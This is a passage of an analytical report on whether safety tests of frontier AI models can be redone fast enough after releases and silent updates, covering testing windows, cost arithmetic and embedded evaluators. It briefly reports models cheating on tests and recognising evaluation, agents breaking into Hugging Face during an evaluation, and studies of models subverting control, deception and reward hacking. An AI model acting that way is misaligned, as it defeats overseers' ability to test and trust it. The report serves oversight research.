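# Whether reverification can keep pace with frontier model releases and silent updates

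## What is being reverified and what keeping pace means

Companies that develop large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour before release, and governments, research institutes and business customers rely on the results. Each result describes one version, but developers keep changing what they serve. Every few weeks, and sometimes without notice, they retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust its filters or move users to a new version. Reverification means establishing whether a safety claim about an earlier version still holds after such a change.

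*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for the most capable ("frontier") models and warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. The paper distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or describes a system's properties. Confirming one claim may take several evaluations, and the verifier may have to repeat them all after an update. It is unclear whether anyone outside the company can do that as fast as the claims expire, especially a verifier in another country with only an ordinary customer's access.

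### The parts of a deployed system

A language model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Users never interact with the weights alone. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product built around it. The deployed system is this complete product, and any part of it can change while the others stay the same.

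| Part | What it does | A typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the input into a probability for each possible next piece of output | Further training yields new weights |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many bits store each weight | Quantisation: the provider rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of the user's message | The provider adds or deletes a line |
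| Classifiers | Screen inputs and outputs and block some of them | The provider moves the threshold for blocking |
| Routing | Decides which model answers a request | The provider sends more requests to a cheaper model |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code or read files | The provider adds a web browser |
| Inference budget | Limits how much computation the model spends on an answer | The provider lowers the default effort |

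In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort such changes into layers. The model layer covers retraining and quantisation. The system layer covers prompts, classifiers, routing, tools and inference budgets. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API (the interface other people's programs use to call the model), as well as switches from one model to another mid-conversation. They observe that governance frameworks focus mainly on the model layer, although many changes happen in the system layer.

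Changes that leave a model's weights alone can still matter a good deal. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which touched the weights. One, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and the company reversed it on 7 April. Another, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality from this instruction. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, including one on which two models each dropped 3%, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. These tests measured quality of work, not safety, but they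 detected a change in behaviour that the first round had missed.

### Checkpoints, snapshots, aliases and silent updates

A checkpoint is the model's weights as saved at one point in training. A developer saves many checkpoints, and may give outside testers one from April but release one from May. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that customers can call by its own identifier, and an alias is a stable name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software that relies on language models, gives `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` as an example of a snapshot and `gpt-4o` as an example of an alias. A program that calls the alias may start to behave differently even though nobody has changed its code.

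Some aliases are designed to change which model they point to. OpenAI's `chat-latest` follows the model that ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists six releases or updates of it between 5 May and 24 November 2026. Aliases are not rare. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of human ratings of language models, 23 of the 129 models had names that could point to a changing model. Of the rest, 73 had published, unchanging weights and 33 were dated snapshots from vendors.

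The form of a model identifier doesn't show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same form, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic guarantees constant weights for the lifetime of an identifier, but adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. This matters for reverification because a claim about safeguards is largely a claim about those classifiers.

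OpenAI has also changed models without renaming them. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a fault in how both models encoded images and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. For either model, results from 24 and 26 September therefore carry the same name but describe different systems.

A silent update is a change that materially affects behaviour and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date. This definition follows Abraham and Bucknall, who used it to build a scorecard of providers' disclosure practices. It covers unannounced changes to classifiers or routing, even if the weights stay the same. An update can also be silent without the provider intending it. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more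 than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful until 10 April. Anthropic could hardly have announced this effect in advance, since it needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

### What an evaluation establishes, and about which object

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) distinguishes evaluations of capability, what a model can do, from evaluations of propensity, how it tends to behave. A capability evaluation might test whether a model can help design a weapon, and a propensity evaluation might test whether it deceives its users. Other tests measure the strength of safeguards, meaning how much effort it takes to get a prohibited answer past the model's refusals and the classifiers around it.

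Different updates call different claims into question. New weights put all of them in doubt. A new tool or a larger inference budget most directly affects claims about capability, because it lets the same weights do more. An edited system prompt affects claims about propensity, and a new classifier threshold affects claims about safeguards. These claims are hard to separate in practice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises existing propensity tests for often confusing a tendency with a capability or with the workings of a refusal mechanism. A verifier who makes that mistake will not know which claim an update has invalidated.

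It matters just as much whether a test covers the model alone or the full system. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* observes that safety evaluations typically describe a model, whereas people use a system with prompts, moderation and routing. Singapore AISI accordingly advises testers to access the system as its users do and to reproduce its tools, filters and memory. But a tester who wants to know the limit of a model's dangerous capability needs the filters off, because a blocked answer looks much like an inability to answer. One safety case can therefore rest on tests of both the bare model and the full system, and the two results go out of date at different times.

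Reverification also has whatever weaknesses the original test had. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Repeating a test after an update can show that it still finds nothing, but cannot strengthen the original finding.

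### Three verifiers

The developer has the weights, logs and release calendar, and can begin testing before anyone else knows a change is coming. It also has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues point out that it judges whether its own system is too risky to release while pursuing speed and market position.

When a developer invites an outside evaluator, the two agree on how much access the evaluator gets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from sending questions and reading answers to inspecting the model's internal activations and retraining it to draw out hidden abilities. Useful intermediate steps include access to a version without harmlessness training and permission to switch off the classifiers. A drawback of early access is that the developer may keep changing the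 model during the weeks of testing, so that the version tested differs from the one released.

A foreign government or treaty body may have access only to the public API, so it can test the product only after release. Charnock and colleagues note that guardrails then hide the model's full capabilities, and that limits on the number of requests may keep the sample too small for a statistically significant result. Developers can also remove API features that testers use. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI withdrew log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each piece of its output, and no longer lets customers set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that prohibit competing use and could plausibly cover benchmarking. A verifier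 with only API access must also notice a silent update before it can test it.

### Three responses to a change

A developer can hold back a finished change until testing is complete. Users then never receive an untested version, but all changes are delayed, including repairs, so a faulty version stays in service while its fix is tested. After the trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic partly adopted this approach, with a broad set of evaluations for every change to that product's system prompt and a waiting period for any change that might reduce intelligence.

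The developer can also release first and leave testing until afterwards, but users then have an unverified system until testing is finished. Or it can rely on the old result, which is reasonable if there is an argument that the change could not have affected the claim. When OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026, it said that the model and its weights were unchanged. That is the beginning of such an argument, though outsiders have to take the statement on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a mixed policy of reviewing major changes as they occur, automatically monitoring fast-changing parts such as API behaviour, and reserving periodic deep assessment for slow-moving matters such as a company's governance.

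### The arithmetic of keeping pace

Let T be the time that one reverification takes and D the average time between changes. Utilisation is the ratio of the two:

utilisation = T / D

Below 1, a single team can finish each round before the next change arrives, at least on average. Above 1, it falls ever further behind. If testing starts on the day of release and each change voids the previous result, the share of time in which the served version is a verified one is

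coverage = max(0, 1 − T / D)

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI provides a reference value for T. According to Charnock and colleagues, it describes at least 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most model evaluations. If the model changes every 45 days, utilisation is 0.62 and coverage is 38%, because users have an untested version for four weeks and a verified one for the remaining 17 days. If it changes every 21 days, utilisation rises to 1.33 and coverage falls to zero, because each result arrives a week after its version has been replaced. A team that insists on finishing every test then accumulates a backlog of about four versions a year.

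Hiring a second team removes the backlog but does not raise coverage. Two teams working in turn could test every version in the 21-day example, but each report would still arrive a week after the version had been replaced. Coverage improves only if the test gets shorter or starts earlier. A head start of H days before release replaces T with T − H, so one week of early access raises coverage in the 45-day example from 38% to 53%, provided that the tested version is the one that ships. An outsider who needs time to notice the change starts late, and that delay is added to T, which lowers coverage.

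The coverage formula also assumes evenly spaced changes. If the gaps alternate between 7 and 35 days, the average is still 21, but a verifier who stops work on each version as soon as it is superseded would have a valid result for the last 7 days of every 42, or 17% of the time. Irregular releases give such a verifier more coverage than the average gap suggests.

Deciding what counts as a change is harder, because a team that handles several kinds of change must add up their utilisations. Suppose a developer replaces the weights every 90 days and edits the system prompt every 14. If both events require the full 28-day evaluation, utilisation is 28/90 + 28/14, or about 2.3, which is more than one team can handle. If a two-day test is enough for a prompt edit, utilisation is 28/90 + 2/14, or about 0.45. The release schedule is the same in both cases, so keeping pace depends on whether the short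 test can support the claim. Any verifier can bring utilisation below 1 by testing less, so the figure is meaningful only once the depth of testing is fixed. The testable question is which kinds of change a team can reverify, at what depth and cost, while keeping utilisation below 1.

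## Release dates and testing windows

Release dates are much better documented than testing windows. Developers announce their releases, so anyone can count the days between models. The time outside evaluators had with a model becomes public only if the developer or the evaluator mentions it, usually in one sentence of a long technical report.

### How often developers release models

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times, starting with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A recount from Epoch's table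 gives the same 17 record-setters, ending with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and a median gap of 48 days. No model released between then and early August scored higher.

A team that tested only the record-setters, at 28 days each, would have a utilisation of about 0.6. Most releases set no record, though. Epoch's table lists seven Anthropic models released from 5 February to 24 July 2026, on average 28 days apart, and only Fable 5 set a record. OpenAI released eleven in the same period, several of them Pro, Mini or Nano variants of one model. An evaluator that works for both companies, as the nonprofit METR does, would need 504 days of work to fully test all 18 models in 169 days, enough to occupy three teams.

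Model releases did not slow in the autumn. Anthropic released three models in September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias changed about every 41 days between May and November.

### How long outside evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing windows mentioned in evaluators' reports and in system cards, the documents developers publish with a new model. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so the figures are second-hand. The table below gives most of them and shows each window as a share of 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit.

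| Model | Released | Evaluator | Testing window | Share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 21% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | 25% |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 54–75% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | Under 25% |
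| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 29% |

None of these windows reached 20 business days. GPT-5 came closest. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, and delivered preliminary results on 1 August. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, put the longest continuous external access to GPT-5 at two to three weeks. For o3, the system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks. These figures agree if the 15 days are working days.

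METR's three weeks in 2025 and UK AISI's three days in 2026 are weak evidence that testing windows are shrinking, because the two evaluators did different work. UK AISI's windows, all for Anthropic models, were under a week, then 8 days, then 3 working days, which are all short but show no clear trend. By contrast, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, although miclchen found no record of how long they could use the model.

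Selection is a bigger problem, because the compilation leaves out the many models whose testers gave no duration. Google appears once, for an early 2024 model that outside groups tested for "a number of weeks". Undisclosed windows could be longer or shorter than the disclosed ones. The list also ends with GPT-5.5, although outside testing continued. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, for strategic deception and sabotage.

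Even a disclosed window can overstate the time spent testing. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch but needed some of that time to set up and report. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

Evaluators also did not always have the model that was released. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and finished on 9 April, two weeks before the release. Outside testers of GPT-4o used a succession of snapshots from March to late June 2024, while the public had the model from 13 May. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the assessors of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. This is better because assessors can repeat their most important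 tests on the final candidate. But a total of 15 days or three weeks does not show how long they had with that candidate, which matters most.

The British and American institutes both tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The Future of Life Institute lists both as testers of GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, so their work on that model largely overlapped. Two institutes working in the same week can check each other's findings or divide the risks, but neither gains time for an experiment that takes three weeks to build. UK AISI's work also shows that a foreign government can test an American model before release if the developer agrees.

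### Twenty business days and the missing assessment of Opus 4.6

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to giving evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models) and most evaluation methods. Signatories must also give independent external evaluators adequate time on the same terms, but may go without them if they search early and fail to appoint anyone qualified.

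Since the figure is only an example, a shorter window is not automatically a breach. Four of the table's twelve rows also predate the Code, published in July 2025. Still, the figure does not seem unusual, since the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard also gives 20 business days or more as the time often needed to assess a substantially novel system.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or secretly work against their users, had no time for the design stage with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. That left twelve days at most, and by Apollo's account the real window was shorter. According to the system card, as miclchen quotes it, Apollo expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time, and it "decided to not provide any formal assessment" at that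 stage.

An evaluator can run existing tests in a few days, so a short testing window is uncomfortable but workable. If those tests are no longer informative, the evaluator has to build new ones, which can't be done in a week even with more computing power or overtime. A missing assessment also affects later versions, because reverification needs an earlier result to confirm. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, 70 days after Opus 4.6. A 28-day evaluation begun when Opus 4.6 came out would have been valid for six weeks and given evaluators a baseline for Opus 4.7.

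### One developer's releases from June to September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. These five dates are on average about 28 days apart, which is as long as one full test, so utilisation for a single team is almost exactly 1. But Epoch AI also lists Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June. With six models in 111 days the average gap falls to 22 days:

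utilisation = 28 / 22.2 ≈ 1.26

A single overlooked release is therefore enough to make a team that can barely keep up fall behind. The table shows the schedule if teams test the models in order, spend 28 days on each and start no test before the model's release date.

| Model | Released | Report from one team | Report from two teams | Successor released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 7 July | 7 July | 1 September |
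| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 4 August | 28 July | 28 September |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 1 September | 21 August | 22 September |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 29 September | 29 September | |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 27 October | 20 October | |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 24 November | 27 October | |

The single team reports on Sonnet 5.5 after 57 days, about twice as long as the test itself takes. Its results are more useful than a utilisation above 1 might suggest, because Anthropic serves three lines of models side by side and a new Sonnet does not replace Opus. Each of the three older models had 60 to 90 days before its successor arrived, and the team had a valid report for 56% of those three periods combined.

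A second team raises this to 64% and almost eliminates the queue. It helps here, unlike with a single line of models, because it can start on Sonnet 5 while the first team is still working on Fable 5. A third team would add nothing for these models, since only the first 28 days after each release remain uncovered.

Suppose instead that one team tests the two Sonnet models, which are smaller, for one week each and the others for the full 28 days. The average test then takes 21 days and utilisation drops to 0.95. Coverage of the three older models rises to 70%, higher than two teams achieve with full tests, though the result for Sonnet 5 rests on a quarter of the testing time. None of these figures includes patches. A two-day check of a fortnightly prompt edit would add 0.14, as before, and raise the single team's utilisation back above 1.

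A lighter test may be enough for a smaller model, depending on how it compares with one that evaluators have already examined. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory may dispense with external evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The reference model must have completed the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, except for small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for harm to occur and know of no difference in the model's tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

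On general capability, Sonnet 5 would pass easily if Fable 5 were the reference. Epoch AI scores Sonnet 5 at 155.9 and Fable 5 at 162.5, and their 90% confidence intervals do not overlap. Opus 5 scores 161.6, with an interval almost identical to Fable 5's, so the index cannot show which of the two is more capable. The Code calls for a wide safety margin when measurements are uncertain, which is a reason to test Opus 5 fully. But a capability index cannot be used to check the last condition. A smaller model may refuse dangerous requests less reliably than a larger one, and a verifier who tested only its capabilities would not notice.

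### What evaluators asked for in July 2026

Some testers said in July that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Axios does not name them, and too few testing windows have been published to confirm a general decline, but those from early 2026 certainly lasted only days. The testers also had trouble using the time they had, because researchers often share a single access point to the model that limits the number of requests. They quickly reach the limit and cannot run large evaluations before release.

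Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, added that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. Evaluators then have to work out how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test, which adds work to already short testing windows. Chan said the windows are short and access is limited because companies grant access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side."

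A longer window before release would help, but some evaluators had come to think that testing should not be timed by the release date. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already argued that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. Such testing suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the consumer, but an AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety evaluation. Any test of a finished model would have come too late to prevent that. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators called for outsiders to test models during training.

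Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) developed the case in September. As well as citing the danger of harm before release, it argued that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A tester who has only the final checkpoint cannot examine those procedures and controls.

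Testing during training would also raise coverage, since a full test that starts 28 days before release can finish on release day. But an evaluator who starts that early has to repeat at least some tests on the final version, or show that the later training could not have affected the result.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its staff and internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to such an arrangement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Both companies have since begun these arrangements, on rather different terms.

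Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a syndicated NDTV report, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

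SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, but it needs approval to publish. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a different weakness, which is its business ties to Anthropic. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

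On 16 November, OpenAI named its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The staff will follow models through training, evaluation and internal use. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot from early December. It will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task intended.

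Several observers thought this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators have narrow remits, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the programme does not meet the commitment. Transluce, one of the evaluators, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

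These projects take weeks or months. If OpenAI kept updating `chat-latest` at the rate it did between May and November, the model would change about three times during Apollo's four-month project. But much of the work concerns procedures, and a finding about procedures can still apply after a model is replaced. If Transluce establishes that OpenAI's internal tests reliably detect deception, outsiders will have more reason to trust those tests' results on the next release without another six-week study. The finding will no longer hold if OpenAI changes the tests or a later model learns to recognise them.

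An institute abroad would benefit mainly from what the evaluators publish. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of other non-public information before publication. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds a fault in an unreleased model, a foreign government cannot learn of it from the public report before the release.

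## What evaluations cost

A foreign institute with no staff inside the company can still test whatever the public API offers, at the price every customer pays. Whether it can afford to do so after every update depends on which costs recur. Fixed costs include writing the tasks, measuring how well human experts do on them and building a safe environment for an AI agent to act in, all before the first run. The marginal cost of running one more version through the finished suite is mostly computing time and fees for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In principle, only the marginal cost recurs with each update.

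### Fixed and marginal costs

The fixed costs of an evaluation can be much larger than the cost of each run. RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, has seven tasks with a limit of eight hours each. Human experts made 71 attempts to provide a baseline, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs. That is up to 568 hours of work, or about $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The survey estimates that the processor time for one run by a model costs $140 to $840, so the baseline cost up to about 68 times as much as a run at the higher price and 400 times as much as one at the lower.

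When AI writes the tasks, running them costs more than creating them. In *SecProbe* (2026), a security test for coding agents, generating a task costs about $0.64 in model fees, or $226 for 353 tasks. Running nine models on the tasks once with each of two agent programs costs about $5,000, or more than $550 per model.

The distinction also breaks down when a test must be replaced. For *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), experts with doctorates stated 341 advanced theorems in a formal language, and other experts reviewed the statements. Models then had to write proofs that a computer could check. With spending capped at $200 per task, one run of the benchmark costs at most $68,200 per model. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved 281 tasks, so when the benchmark appeared on 26 November 2026, only 60 tasks were left on which a later model could improve on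 Astra. Once models solve most of those, the organisers will have to pay experts for new ones. Safety tests also need replacing. The experiments that Apollo had no time to develop for Claude Opus 4.6 were a fixed cost that arose between two releases.

### What published runs cost

The best public accounts of evaluation costs come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, with a single run for each combination of model and agent program. The cheapest benchmark averaged $13 per evaluation and the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, over $450. The team never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it estimated the cost at about $20,000.

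*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used the leaderboard's later data to estimate a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on a selection of these benchmarks. The highest recorded costs for seven of them total $7,630. The largest is $2,829 for a run of GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. The $2,829 does not include the caching discount that providers give when a model rereads the same text. The cheapest GAIA run on the leaderboard cost $7.80.

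Part of this range comes from the models' prices. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that the hardest level of GAIA cost $1,265 to run with GPT-4.5 and $9 with DeepSeek-R1 in April 2025. The agent software, or scaffold, also affects the cost because it controls the model's tools, memory and retries. The survey describes a $22,000 comparison by the Exgentic project, which found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks and traced it to the choice of scaffold. Higher spending does not reliably improve results. One GAIA run cost $2,828 and got 28.5% of the answers right, while another agent reached 57.6% for $1,686.

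Published costs can also be wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated HAL's costs from its token logs and found that one run's listed cost of $489 should have been about $42. The listed cost was 11.7 times the correct amount because of how cached text was counted. Budgets based on such figures are rough, order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Why agent tests are hard to shrink

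Researchers have greatly shrunk static benchmarks, in which a model answers each question once and uses no tools. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied HELM, a collection of 65,000 examples that could require over $10,000 or 4,000 processor hours for a single model. They cut the computation by 100 to 200 times and kept nearly the same ranking. Their method roughly estimates a new model's rank from a few examples and uses more examples only if the model appears to be near the top. This works because many questions provide the same information about which model is better. Even the full set often could not distinguish models ranked next to each other.

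Agent benchmarks offer less to cut. They usually have dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, and each one requires a long chain of actions. Ndzomga proposed keeping only those tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solves a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is

information = p(1 − p)

A task provides the most information when half of the agents solve it, and only about a fifth as much when 5% do. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, so the survey estimates that agent evaluations can be made 2 to 3.5 times cheaper. It identifies no general way to reduce the cost of tests in which the agent has to train a model.

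Both methods are designed to preserve the order of the models, but a safety claim usually concerns an absolute level. Suppose a developer claims that its model solves fewer than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If every model in a new generation gains 15 points, their order stays the same, but the claim may now be false. Ndzomga found that under various changes of agents and scaffolds, the correlation between the short and the full ranking stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, but the share of variation in full scores that the short test could predict fell from 90% to as little as 54%. Ndzomga advises against the method where absolute capability claims are needed.

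The filter also discards the hard tasks, where a new capability would appear first. GPT-6 Astra solved 66 AutoformBench tasks that none of the other eight models solved, and a filter based on those eight would have dropped all 66.

### How much computing the model may use

A verifier might instead save money by letting the model use fewer tokens on each task, but this risks underestimating what the model can do. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a skilled human, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished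 with a limit below 30 million tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe these results in their technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models on five benchmarks, with five attempts at each task under each of two conditions, and added earlier data from two hacking tests. Newer models generally made better use of a large token budget than older ones. If a verifier repeats last year's test with the same token limit, the scores are comparable, but the limit may hide more of the new version's ability than it hid of the old one's. A low spending limit can also hide ability. On *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 11.0% to 19.2% when the limit rose from $5 to $10 per task.

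More computing does not always raise scores. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget raised scores for attacking computer systems but hardly raised them for defending those systems. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This does not contradict UK AISI's result, because the setting controls how much a model thinks before it acts, whereas UK AISI extended the whole attempt and allowed repeated submissions. In UK AISI's hacking tests, the model also learned whether it had succeeded. An attacker can often see whether an exploit works, but feedback in a biology laboratory is much slower, so the gains there may be smaller.

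Studies differ on where the gains end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levels off in every release period it examined. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents were still improving at 100 million tokens, though ever more slowly. A verifier therefore has to find the plateau for each kind of task, and may have to find it again after a major update. UK AISI and the security company Irregular suggest looking for the budget at which each success costs least. Testing at that budget is economical, but a model may solve harder tasks with a larger one, so the results cannot establish an upper limit on capability.

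### What falling prices do for the verifier

Cottier estimates in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Even at the slowest rate, performance that costs $10,000 today would cost about $1,100 a year from now.

A verifier gets little of this saving, because much of it comes from newer models that match older models' performance at a lower price, and the verifier has to test the model people are using, at that model's price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that overall benchmarking costs are rising even though inference is getting cheaper, and attributes this to demand for larger models that reason at greater length.

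Providers sometimes lower the price of an existing model, as OpenAI did when it cut o3's price by 80%. This makes both retesting and misuse cheaper. If a safety claim depends on an attack being expensive, a price cut can invalidate it even though the model hasn't changed.

### A yearly budget

The table estimates the yearly cost of running tests for one developer with one deployed system. It assumes that every reverification repeats the whole suite and that prices stay constant, and it excludes staff costs. HAL and AutoformBench, which are not safety tests, stand in for safety tests of similar length.

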